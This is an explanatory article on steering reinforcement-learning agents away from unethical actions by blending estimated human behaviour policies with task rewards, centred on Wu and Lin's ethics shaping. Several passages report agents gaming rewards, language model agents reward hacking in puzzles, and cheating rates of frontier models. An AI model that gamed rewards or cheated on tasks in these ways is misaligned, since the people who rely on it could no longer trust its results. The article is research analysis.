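# Blending a human behaviour policy with a reinforcement-learning policy to make agents avoid unethical actions

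## Why task rewards leave harm unpunished, and what human behaviour can add

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The designer usually bases the reward on the task, such as points scored or parcels delivered. Harm to bystanders affects training only if the designer has included it in the reward. Some researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically, try to fill this gap with records of human conduct. They use the records to estimate how people usually act in each situation, then blend that estimate with what the agent learns from its reward. The agent still pursues its task, but it becomes less likely to do things that people almost never do.

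### The basic terms

Suppose a delivery robot in a shopping centre must leave a parcel at a counter, but a queue of people is in the way. The robot can push through the queue or walk round it. The *state* is the robot's current situation, including where it and the people are standing. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as pushing through or walking round. The *reward* is the number it receives after each step. If the designer gives 10 for the delivery and subtracts 1 for every step, pushing through in three steps earns 7, while walking round in four earns 6. Neither total takes account of the people in the queue.

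The agent tries to maximise its *return*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview of the field, defines this as the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. For the robot, γ is 1, so the return is a plain sum.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. An agent learns its *task policy* from the task reward alone, and the robot's task policy pushes through the queue with probability 0.9. That probability is based on *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Here, pushing has a Q-value of 7 and walking round has 6.

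Agents build these values up from experience. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a standard rule named SARSA:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

After each step, the agent adds the reward it has just received to its estimate for the next step, then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that sum. If the robot had valued pushing at 5, then lost 1 for a step and reached a point it valued at 8, the sum would be 7. With α at 0.1, the estimate would rise from 5 to 5.2.

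An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would push every time. A *Boltzmann policy* instead makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. These probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values, so if the Q-value of pushing is higher by 1, the odds of pushing are exp(1/τ) to 1. At a temperature of 0.455 those odds are 9 to 1, which gives the robot's 0.9 probability of pushing. At a temperature of 1 the robot would push 73% of the time, and as the temperature nears zero the probability of pushing approaches 1.

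The *human policy* gives the probability that a person would take each action in the same state. In this example, people push through the queue with probability 0.01. The most direct way to estimate such probabilities is *behaviour cloning*, learning to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. If 10 out of 1,000 people in the recordings pushed, the cloned policy pushes with probability 0.01.

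*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain people's behaviour. Walking round takes people one more step than pushing, so an observer who assumes that they, like the robot, want to save time must conclude that their reward includes a penalty for pushing. If they choose by the Boltzmann rule at the robot's temperature, pushing one time in a hundred implies a penalty of about 3.1. Another agent can optimise the inferred reward in places where nobody made a recording, which is an advantage over cloning. However, the inferred penalty depends on what the observer assumed about people's aims.

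The last of the basic terms is *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. For each action, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weights it by the first probability, and adds up the results:

D(task ‖ human) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.82

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, which is for the action that the robot favours and people avoid. The measure is not symmetric, so the same two policies give a different value, 2.22, when the human policy comes first.

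### How a goal-only reward favours the shortcut

Pushing maximises the robot's reward, so a better learning algorithm would only make the robot push more reliably. Wu and Lin give harsher examples, such as an agent that robs a pharmacy because it is rewarded for getting the drug, or one that passes an injured person because it is rewarded for a short journey. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) repeats some well-known harmless ones, including a game-playing agent that pauses the game forever to avoid losing and a sorting program that always returns an empty list, which counts as sorted.

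The effect is easy to produce in training. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which cows and other passive creatures are easy food, though an agent can live by farming instead. An agent trained only on the game's own reward killed a passive creature in 95% of episodes. Unprovoked attacks on distant hostile creatures were very rare in the same game, at about 1.4 per 100,000 steps. An agent trained only on a task reward learns the harms that increase that reward, and these can be hard to predict.

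Language model agents show the same gap. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote a set of small grid puzzles as text. Each puzzle keeps two scores, the reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In a puzzle with a shortcut through a hazardous area, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. The prompts did not state the aim of the puzzles, which could explain the gap. To test this, Çağatan and Zhao told one model that its job in a boat race was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, about half of what was attainable. Training smaller models further on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve the hidden score, because the models settled into a rewarded routine before they found the safe one.

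Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security company Gray Swan, listed cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### What a list of penalties leaves out

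The obvious remedy is to penalise the harm in the reward, which works where a designer can name the harm and a program can detect it. With any penalty above 1 for pushing, the robot does better to walk round. Singh and colleagues subtracted 10 points for each violation, and their strictest agents almost stopped killing. The loss in task performance was about 16% of the return.

Writing ethics into the reward is difficult because the designer has to cover so many situations. Wu and Lin imagine a shopping robot whose designer would have to foresee lost children, wet floors and elderly customers in need of help, and then choose a sensible reward or penalty for each. Whether an act is wrong also depends on the circumstances. This was a problem even in the Craftax study, which had only three rules. Its rule against unprovoked attacks was based only on distance, so an agent that killed a distant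 archer who was shooting at it would have committed a violation.

Numerical penalties are hard to set. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) points out that moral considerations and task rewards share no common scale. A penalty of 2 stops the robot from pushing into the queue when pushing saves one step, but not when the queue grows and pushing saves five. Similar average returns can also hide differences in how much harm agents do in their worst episodes. Singh and colleagues compared two agents with similar returns, one trained on a weighted sum of reward and penalties, the other on an objective that stopped crediting return once an episode had more than one killing. In the worst tenth of their episodes, the first agent averaged 2.20 killings and the second 1.04.

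### What imitation leaves out

One could drop the task reward and train the agent only to copy people, which is called behaviour cloning. This needs few resources and scales well, but *Robot Air Hockey* (2024), a study of robot learning, notes that a cloned policy is no better than its data and that its errors compound when it has little data. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation missing from the recordings, where its next prediction is worse.

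A delivery robot that perfectly copied the people in a shopping centre would browse, chat and go home without delivering anything. To learn deliveries by imitation, it would need recordings of people making them. Wu and Lin object that such data are expensive, that they tend to come from a handful of people whose quirks then carry too much weight, and that those people may not know the best way to do the job. Inverse reinforcement learning needs the same recordings, and it handles norms that depend on earlier events poorly unless the state includes that history. For example, someone who leaves a queue for a moment may return to their old place, but in a snapshot they look just like a queue-jumper.

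### The premise that ordinary behaviour is mostly ethical

Wu and Lin propose that the designer write a reward for the task alone. The rest comes from recordings of people's everyday activities, such as shopping, jogging or wandering about, which are plentiful. The proposal relies on their explicit assumption that "the majority of human behavior, regardless which goals they are achieving ...".

The variety of goals matters because it stops any one destination from dominating the pooled data. Joggers and shoppers head for different places, but the data still shows the behaviour they share, such as going round a queue. So if an agent often does something that almost nobody in the data does, it has probably broken a shared rule.

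The claim that human behaviour probably shows what is ethical can fail in two ways. First, people avoid some actions for reasons unrelated to ethics. Few people carry forty kilos up a staircase, for example, but a robot that does so wrongs nobody. Second, some wrongs are common. If half the crowd pushes at rush hour, the human policy pushes with probability 0.5 and gives the people in the queue little protection. Wu and Lin limit the claim to decisions that do not depend on the agent's goal, such as helping an injured person, and they assumed the premise without testing it on real recordings. Ghasemi and Crowley make a weaker assumption. They treat human demonstrations as partial and imperfect guidance that can give the agent a coarse direction, such as avoiding clearly harmful actions, which it then refines through interaction.

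Matching human behaviour is therefore not the same as acting ethically. Some studies replace the human policy with a *moral classifier*, a model trained on labelled text to judge whether a described action is acceptable, but satisfying the classifier is not the same as acting ethically either. Suppose the robot is carrying a defibrillator to someone who has collapsed beyond the queue. Most people walk round queues, and a classifier might well mark "pushes through a queue" as wrong, yet pushing through may be the right thing to do. A good score can also be misleading. One model in Çağatan and Zhao's puzzles scored nearly full marks for not resisting being switched off, but it had mistaken the switch-off square for an object to collect and walked into it.

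### Where the human side can enter

A human policy that pushes one time in a hundred does not influence the robot until someone connects it to the robot's learning or its choice of action. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, sorted earlier studies by the component that researchers changed to get ethical behaviour. They listed 22 that changed the reward, eight the policy, three the value function and two the training objective. A few studies appeared under more than one heading.

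Wu and Lin change the reward. Rossi and Mattei describe a system that learns one policy from rewards and another from examples of acceptable behaviour, such as films that a parent allows. A setting shifts control between the two. A later version for longer tasks combines the policies with a bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) leaves the trained agent unchanged and uses a set of classifiers to adjust its action probabilities at the moment of choice. Violations fell as the classifiers' weight rose to 0.8. Ghasemi and Crowley discuss a method in which training maximises expected reward minus λ times the distance between the agent's action probabilities and those of a chosen model policy.

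All four approaches need a *blending weight*, a number that sets how much human behaviour counts relative to the task reward. The table applies each approach to the queue, with illustrative weights.

| Entry point | What changes | At the queue |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Training adds a penalty for actions that people rarely take | A penalty of 2 turns pushing's lead of 1 into a deficit of 1 |
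| The choice between two policies | A selector decides which policy acts in each state | The human policy takes over at the queue, and the chance of pushing is 0.01 |
| The action probabilities | A formula merges the two sets of probabilities before the agent acts | An equal average of 0.9 and 0.01 gives a 0.455 chance of pushing |
| The training objective | Training maximises task reward minus a weighted distance from the human policy | The larger the weight, the closer the chance of pushing comes to 0.01 |

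## Turning records of human behaviour into a policy

So far the human policy for the queue has been a plain frequency. Since 10 people in 1,000 pushed through, the probability of pushing is 0.01. Wu and Lin instead use a formula designed for a different kind of data. On the same recordings, it gives a probability of pushing so close to zero that the decimal would begin with more than 1,250 zeros. The choice of estimator can therefore matter as much as how the human policy is later mixed in.

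### A formula for right and wrong labels

The formula comes from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*. In their setting a teacher watches an agent learn and sometimes labels its last action "right" or "wrong". Each label is correct with probability C, which they call the consistency of the feedback. Let D(a) be the number of "right" labels for action a minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the labels err independently, and the action was as likely as not to be right beforehand, the probability that it is right is

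C^D(a) / [C^D(a) + (1 − C)^D(a)]

Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one right action, the one the teacher has in mind. An action is then right only if all the others are wrong, so one multiplies its probability of being right by each of the others' probability of being wrong. The denominators are the same whichever action one starts from, so they drop out:

P(a) ∝ C^D(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D over the other actions)

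Wu and Lin apply this to recordings of ordinary behaviour, which contain no labels. They count each recorded choice as one "right". Since nothing counts as "wrong", they subtract the average count in each state, which leaves uncommon actions with negative values. At the queue, counts of 990 and 10 average 500, so walking round gets 490 and pushing gets −490. Centred counts add up to zero, so the sum over the other actions is always −D(a), and the formula reduces to

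P(a) ∝ C^D(a) × (1 − C)^(−D(a)) = [C / (1 − C)]^D(a)

Wu and Lin describe C as the confidence level of the feedback, although Griffith and colleagues warn in a footnote that consistency and confidence differ. Wu and Lin set C to 0.95, so C/(1 − C) is 19, and the odds between two actions are 19 raised to the difference in their counts. Subtracting the average does not change that difference, so the raw counts would give the same probabilities. The result is a Boltzmann policy with counts in place of Q-values and a temperature of about 0.34.

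### What one extra observation does

If 10 people went round the queue on the left and 9 on the right, the estimated odds of going left are 19 to 1. Suppose that 52% of people go left in the long run. After 100 people, left leads by 4 and the estimated odds are 130,321 to 1. After 1,000 people, left leads by 40 and the odds exceed 10^51 to 1. As more data are added, the estimated probability of going left approaches 100% instead of 52%.

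This happens because the formula estimates which one action is right, assuming that 95% of labels are correct. If that assumption described the crowd, about 95% of people would pass on the same side, and a 52 to 48 split would almost never occur. The formula therefore turns a slight preference for left or right into a rule, though it errs in a harmless direction for pushing, where nearly everyone agrees.

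It is also doubtful that the recorded actions are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, note that a teacher who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. People in a crowd also follow whoever is in front, so a family of five walking in line adds five to the count, even though they may have made only one decision.

A lower C slows the sharpening but doesn't stop it. Cederborg and colleagues used 0.7. At that value each extra observation multiplies the odds by 2.33, so a lead of 40 still gives odds of more than 10^14 to 1. C would have to be about 0.501 to recover the actual odds of 99 to 1 from the queue recordings, and a longer recording would need a different value. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong values of C on labels that were correct 80% of the time. Assuming 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. Assuming 1.0 sped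 up learning in their two small games, though they warn that an overestimate can produce a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

They also had to adjust their experiments to fit the assumption of a single right action. Where a state had several optimal actions, they subtracted 10 points for all but one. Cederborg and colleagues dropped the assumption and judged each action separately, using the first formula above. They asked 26 volunteers to judge moves in the maze game Pac-Man and compared the results with those of a simulated teacher based on one winning strategy. Agents guided by the volunteers averaged 462 and 413 points on two boards, against 444 and 372 with the simulated teacher and 426 and 354 with no teacher. The volunteers' guidance probably worked better because they accepted several good ways to win, while the simulated teacher marked sound moves as wrong if they differed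 from its own.

The separate version would suit a crowd that passes on both sides, but it needs the "wrong" labels. If it were applied to raw counts of recorded behaviour, the ten people who pushed would count as ten approvals, and it would rate pushing as almost certainly right.

### Smoothed frequencies

Behaviour cloning can keep the proportions instead. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), a theoretical paper on learning from demonstrations, gives this estimate for problems with a limited number of states:

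P(a) = (times people took a + 1) / (visits to the state + number of actions)

The formula adds one imaginary observation of each action to keep every probability above zero. If the human policy gave an action zero probability and the agent ever took it, the KL divergence would be infinite. At the queue, the probability of pushing becomes 11/1,002, or about 0.011. The table gives both estimates for a choice between two actions.

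| Recorded choices | Commoner action, Griffith formula with C = 0.95 | Commoner action, smoothed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 against 0 | 95% | 67% |
| 10 against 9 | 95% | 52% |
| 52 against 48 | 99.999% | 52% |
| 520 against 480 | Short of 100% by less than 1 part in 10^51 | 52% |
| 990 against 10 | Short of 100% by less than 1 part in 10^1,253 | 98.9% |

More data bring the smoothed estimate closer to what people do. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that if the demonstrations come independently from one fixed policy, the KL divergence from that policy to the estimate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This guarantee is an average over the states that the demonstrators visit. If the demonstrators are shoppers, it guarantees little about the estimate in a loading bay they never enter, though a delivery robot may spend half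 its time there.

In a state that nobody visited, both methods give every action the same probability. With four actions available in the loading bay, driving into a worker would get 25%, the same as stopping. Equal probabilities can also do harm because a penalty for distance from the human policy would push the robot towards acting at random there. The two methods give different results from the first observation onwards. If one person enters and turns left, the smoothed estimate gives left 40% and each other action 20%. The Griffith formula gives left 86% and the others 4.5% each, so a single visitor can make three harmless actions look like ones people avoid.

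Counting also requires situations to repeat, and a robot that measures positions in centimetres rarely encounters exactly the same situation twice. A designer must either group similar situations together or fit a function that covers them all. In *HAVA*, a study of a simulated car at a junction, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the lowest and highest speeds that drivers choose at each point. This range does not reflect how often drivers choose each speed, so one reckless driver can widen it as much as a thousand would. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish antisocial but legal driving from considerate driving, and they suggest using frequencies as a possible remedy.

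### Whether common behaviour is ethical

Even a perfect estimate of how often people take each action describes only what they do. Psychologists distinguish *descriptive norms* (what most people do) from *injunctive norms* (what people approve of), and *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) applies this distinction to machines. As evidence that the two differ, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites research showing that most people cheat a little, which would cause harm if machines copied it.

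A designer could delete the bad behaviour from the recordings before training a policy on them. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that the machine's norms would then rest on the principles of whoever did the deleting, and those principles would also need a defence. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that more data cannot help, because facts about what people chose, however many there are, do not settle what they ought to have chosen.

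These arguments refute the definition of ethics as common behaviour. Wu and Lin need only the weaker claim that common behaviour is usually a reliable sign of what is ethical. That claim is partly empirical, and researchers could test it by asking people to judge recorded actions and comparing the judgements with how often each action appears in the records. However, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), on a system trained to predict moral judgements, cites evidence that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe that most people avoid it. Some of the agreement would therefore come from the judges' own sense of what is usual.

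Emergencies are a harder case for the premise, because the decisions that matter most are recorded least often. Suppose a year of footage shows three people finding someone who has collapsed. If two help and one walks past, the Griffith formula gives helping 95% and smoothed frequencies give it 60%. If two walk past, the formula gives walking past 95%, so with this few cases, one person in a hurry can reverse a confident estimate.

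Norms also differ between groups. If 600 people come from a town where everyone stands on the right of an escalator and 400 from one where everyone stands on the left, a robot that uses smoothed frequencies will follow neither custom reliably, while one that uses the Griffith formula will follow the majority's custom everywhere. Labelling the recordings by group would help. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, suggest separating demonstrations by user for a similar reason.

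Finally, a robot's options differ from a person's. Someone stuck behind a queue can say "excuse me" and slip through a gap that a wide robot would have to push through. The robot can wait an hour without getting bored, but people almost never do this, so waiting would be unusual under a human policy even though it is the robot's most considerate option.

### What a mixture of goals can cancel

Wu and Lin answer the worry about bias by pointing to the variety of goals in their data, which cancels out some biases. If half the people in a hall are heading for the station on the left and half for the car park on the right, the pooled data show no strong preference for either direction. But the cancellation is never exact, and the Griffith formula magnifies whatever remains. If 505 people turn left and 495 turn right, the formula puts the odds on left at about six trillion to 1, and a method that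 penalises actions people almost never take would then penalise turning right. Smoothed frequencies would put the probability of left at 50.5%, so the variety of goals answers the worry much better with that estimator than with the one Wu and Lin chose.

The argument also fails when different goals create the same temptation. Drivers on their way to work, school or the airport all save time by speeding, so combining their data doesn't remove the speeding. An agent that Varys and colleagues trained on such data learned to speed. The goals of people in one place are also less varied than the argument requires. Wu and Lin suggest gathering data from people shopping or wandering in any commercial district, but most visitors there want to buy something.

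They also propose keeping only recent observations for each state, so that a norm can fade from the human policy when people stop following it. However, this would leave even fewer records of emergencies.

### Real and simulated people

Wu and Lin generated the "human" data for their experiments with a random walk that obeyed ethical rules, rather than recording people. In one task, a robot crosses a room full of babies to fetch milk. The simulated people avoid stepping on quiet babies, and comfort crying ones next to them, with probability 0.95. The method assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, and these rules guaranteed that the data would fit that assumption.

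Other studies that mix human conduct with a task reward also simulated the human behaviour. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. They trained a policy with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten, replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error, and recorded 100 demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning recovered a strong aversion to eating ghosts from these demonstrations. This was made easier because the number of ghosts eaten was one of only four features the method could use to explain the behaviour. Noothigattu and colleagues write that they would have preferred human demonstrations. Varys and colleagues generated their drivers with a standard traffic model, varying the top speed and acceleration. Griffith and colleagues, who were studying faster learning rather than ethics, used a simulated teacher throughout.

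Such experiments can show that an agent will learn a rule that the human policy contains, but not that recordings of real people contain the rule, or that an estimator would find it among their habits and shared errors. Random mistakes on 3% of moves average out, but real people often make the same mistakes. A developer who writes the simulated humans also risks what Vishwanath and colleagues call "anecdotal ethics", methods built around the developers' own moral sensitivities. They warned against this in their review of the field, where they found that most algorithms came with no statement of whose ethics they followed.

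### Recent work with real behaviour

Researchers have mined real records for norms, though usually without training a reinforcement-learning agent on them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys this work, including studies of coding conventions among Python developers and of events between countries. A model that combined norms with probabilities explained the events between countries better than one that used probabilities alone.

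Traffic is the richest source of records of human behaviour. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) learned unwritten driving constraints from vehicle movements that drones filmed at 25 frames a second. Their model scores each movement, giving low scores to movements typical of human drivers, and a planner rejects any movement that scores above 0.05. They report that the planned routes violated the learned constraint 0.0% of the time. But the planner enforces that same constraint, and even a constraint that permitted every movement would have a violation rate of 0.0%, so the result shows that the planner works but not whether the constraint captures considerate driving.

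Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, took a different approach to distinguishing good behaviour from common behaviour. They recorded 3,456 encounters among 96 people, with one player controlling a car and the other a pedestrian at a crossing. Players earned 50 points for passing first, lost points for changing speed, and incurred a heavy penalty for a collision. The study compared encounters that scored well for both players with those that scored badly, rather than looking at what people usually did. Good encounters became predictable early, one player yielded while the other went ahead, and the order of passing reflected who had the advantage.

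Yang and colleagues put these principles into a language model's instructions and trained a small, fast policy to copy its decisions. Pairs of one human and this policy scored 43% higher than pairs of humans. In games between agents, the policy also beat four agents trained to imitate the recordings. The imitator trained only on the best encounters did worse than those trained on more varied ones, apparently because its data included no recoveries from a bad start. This is a practical drawback of deleting bad behaviour from the data. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination, but this claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because their own policy began with a large language model's knowledge and the imitators did not. They also report that the principles worked as reward terms in reinforcement learning, where agents trained on the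 task reward alone did poorly.

The researchers still defined "good" with a score they wrote, and it measures coordination more than ethics. The car tended to go first even from equal starting positions, because the pedestrian had more to lose in a collision. An agent that learned this pattern would coordinate smoothly by letting the stronger party go first.

Disapproval is another source of evidence about norms. *NormGym* (2026) is a test in which an agent joins an unfamiliar community and must infer its norms, drawn from a set of 50 arbitrary ones, while pursuing its own goals. The agent can see what others do and the public sanction that follows each violation. The sanctions let it distinguish actions people avoid because they are forbidden from actions they have no reason to take, which it could not do by counting actions alone.

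## Ethics shaping: rewards and penalties for departing from the human policy

Wu and Lin developed *ethics shaping*, a method for training agents to learn ethics from everyday human behaviour. During training, it adds a second reward to the task reward, which is negative when the agent does what people almost never do and positive when it does what people almost always do. They knew of no earlier proposal to learn ethical behaviour from ordinary human data.

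The method is based on reward shaping, which researchers normally use to speed up learning. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly, so the designer adds small rewards along the way. Wu and Lin instead use the extra reward to change the behaviour the agent settles on. Because only the reward changes, a designer can use the method with most reinforcement-learning algorithms.

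### The formula

In each state, the method compares the agent's current policy with the human policy and computes D, the KL divergence with the agent's policy first. The shaping reward H for taking action a in state s is then

H(s, a) = −c_n × D, if the agent favours a more than people do, and people take it with probability below t_n

H(s, a) = +c_p × D, if the agent favours a less than people do, and people take it with probability above t_p

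H(s, a) = 0 in all other cases

The blending weights are c_n for penalties and c_p for bonuses. Wu and Lin specify only that the threshold t_n should be close to zero and the threshold t_p should be high. The penalty is for things machines do but shouldn't, such as cutting in line, while the bonus is for things they fail to do, such as stopping for someone who is badly hurt.

The thresholds exclude ordinary differences of taste from shaping. If 60% of people turn left in a corridor, an agent that always turns right gets neither a penalty nor a bonus. But the thresholds also exclude common wrongs. At rush hour, when half the crowd pushes through the queue, the shaping reward is zero whether or not the robot does the same, so only the task reward counts.

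### The queue, step by step

The shaping reward enters the SARSA update next to the task reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + H(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the delivery robot has already learned to push with probability 0.9 when the designer turns on the shaping, with both weights at 1 and thresholds of 0.05 and 0.9. People push with probability 0.01, so the divergence is about 3.82. The robot now receives a penalty of 3.82 c_n for pushing and a reward of 3.82 c_p for walking round.

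When the robot pushes, it loses 1 for the step and reaches a state it values at 8. Without shaping, the sum is 7, which matches its old estimate for pushing. Shaping reduces the sum to 3.18, so at α = 0.1 the estimate falls from 7 to 6.62. One update for walking round raises the estimate for that action from 6 to 6.38. The Boltzmann rule then gives pushing a probability of 0.63, and the divergence drops to 2.23, so the next penalty and bonus are smaller.

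The table shows how the shaping fades as the robot's policy approaches the human one. The last two columns give the total return from each action, including the shaping reward at that moment.

| Probability of pushing | Divergence | Return from pushing | Return from walking round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.82 | 3.18 | 9.82 |
| 0.50 | 1.61 | 5.39 | 7.61 |
| 0.28 | 0.71 | 6.29 | 6.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 6.86 | 6.14 |
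| 0.01 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

If the robot matched people exactly, the shaping would vanish and the robot would favour pushing again. Learning instead settles at a pushing probability of about 0.28, still far above the human figure of 0.01. At that point, the remaining shaping gives walking round an advantage of 0.42 over pushing.

In practice the robot would behave better than one would expect from this number. Wu and Lin use the Boltzmann policy only for the comparison with people. Their agents take the action with the highest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. Walking round has the higher Q-value at the settling point, so the robot walks round nearly every time.

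That result depends on the weights. When the robot is indifferent between the two actions, the divergence is 1.61, so the two weights must add up to more than about 0.62 for the shaping to outweigh the one point that pushing saves. Below that, the robot still pushes almost every time, despite the penalties. If the queue grows and pushing saves five points, the weights must add up to more than 3.1. A penalty set by hand can also be outweighed in this way.

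These figures use the plain frequency of pushing as the human policy. Wu and Lin's estimator, with its near-zero probabilities, would give a divergence of about 2,597 on the same recordings. That divergence would be about ten times larger if the recordings were ten times longer with the same proportions, so a designer who chose c_n for one set of recordings could not safely keep it for another.

### The same penalty for every rare action

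The divergence describes the whole state, and the action determines only whether the shaping reward is positive, negative or zero. Small departures from human behaviour can therefore incur the same penalty as large ones.

Suppose the robot can also wait behind the queue. People do this with probability 0.005 and the robot with probability 0.006, while it still pushes with probability 0.9. The divergence is now 3.83, almost all of it due to pushing. Yet the robot also receives a penalty of 3.83 c_n for waiting, because people rarely wait and the robot waits slightly more often than they do. If the robot's probability of waiting were 0.004, it would receive no penalty for waiting. A penalty based on each action's own probabilities would be more sensible, since the logarithm of 0.006/0.005 is only 0.18.

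The size of the penalty also depends on the temperature. With the same Q-values, the divergence is 3.82 at a temperature of 0.455 and 2.79 at a temperature of 1, even though an agent that always takes the highest-valued action would behave identically at both.

Oddly, the bonus is also largest for the worst-behaved agent. A robot that pushes nine times in ten earns more for walking round than one that pushes half the time. A robot trained with SARSA cannot exploit this deliberately, because SARSA does not plan for how changes in the robot's policy will affect later rewards. Earlier researchers had also used rewards that change during training. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (2002) compared fixed and changing shaping rewards on a simulated walking task, on the grounds that fixed rewards cannot express some kinds of prior knowledge.

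### Why the best policy changes

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a designer can add rewards without changing which policy is best. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ must have the form

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is a *potential*, a number the designer assigns to each state. It works like height on a hill. A walker gains height going up and loses it going down, so the total change depends only on where the walk starts and ends.

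With this extra reward, the Q-value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same and the best action does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary, in the sense that, without further assumptions about the original task, any other kind of extra reward may lead to a worse policy for that task.

Ethics shaping does not meet the condition. Both of the robot's routes start at the queue and end at the counter, so with γ = 1 a potential-based reward would add the same total to each. Ethics shaping instead subtracts 3.82 c_n from the route that pushes through and adds 3.82 c_p to the route that walks round, so it can make walking round the better choice. A shaping reward that met the condition would leave the robot pushing, whatever potential the designer chose.

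The designer gives up the theorem's guarantee, so it no longer follows that the agent will still do its task well or that its behaviour will change only as intended. In a related objection, Ghasemi and Crowley argue that putting ethics into a single reward, whether by shaping or by combining preferences, invites perverse incentives and hides the trade-offs between values. They leave open whether reinforcement learning can avoid using a single reward, since even methods built to keep values separate may end up reducing them to one number.

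### Collecting the bonus twice

In the best-known perverse incentive in reward shaping, an agent collects rewards by looping instead of reaching its goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist can keep gaining points by going back and forth without ever reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Potential-based shaping removes the gain because a step back loses the 3 points added for the step forward.

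The bonus in ethics shaping can create the same kind of loop. In one of Wu and Lin's tasks, a robot comforts a crying baby by stepping onto the baby's square, and it receives the bonus for doing so. The state contains only the robot's position, not whether the baby has already been comforted, so the robot receives the bonus again on a second visit.

Suppose the baby is one square off the robot's route. Stepping there and back loses the robot 2 points, so the detour is worthwhile if the bonus exceeds 2. But the detour returns the robot to the same square, and therefore to the same state. If the robot always takes the highest-valued action, any bonus large enough to make it take the detour once will make it do so repeatedly.

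This is limited because the bonus shrinks as the robot's Q-value for comforting the baby rises and its policy gets closer to the human one. The bonus disappears once the robot favours comforting more than people do. If people comfort the baby with probability 0.95 and the robot has only two options, the divergence is 0.83 when the robot is indifferent between them, and the loop can become its preferred choice only if c_p is above about 2.4. Wu and Lin's estimator could make the bonus larger and the safe range for c_p narrower. Random exploration would also occasionally take the robot out of a loop.

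Wu and Lin's learning curves for the task show no sign of lasting loops, since the agent with shaping converged about as fast as the agent without it. However, they report results for the best settings they tried, and their search would tend to discard settings that produced loops. Recording in the state which babies the agent has comforted would be a more dependable remedy.

### Three experiments

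Each of Wu and Lin's experiments uses simulated people and compares a SARSA agent with ethics shaping to one without.

In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid from one corner to the other. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The grid contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Stepping onto a crying baby's square comforts it, but stepping onto any other baby's square hurts it. The task reward doesn't account for either event. The simulated people avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones 95% of the time.

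With shaping, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, with no significant effect on how fast it learned the task. The test was favourable for task performance, because the grid has 48,620 shortest routes, all 18 steps long, which gave the robot many chances to avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones without taking a longer route.

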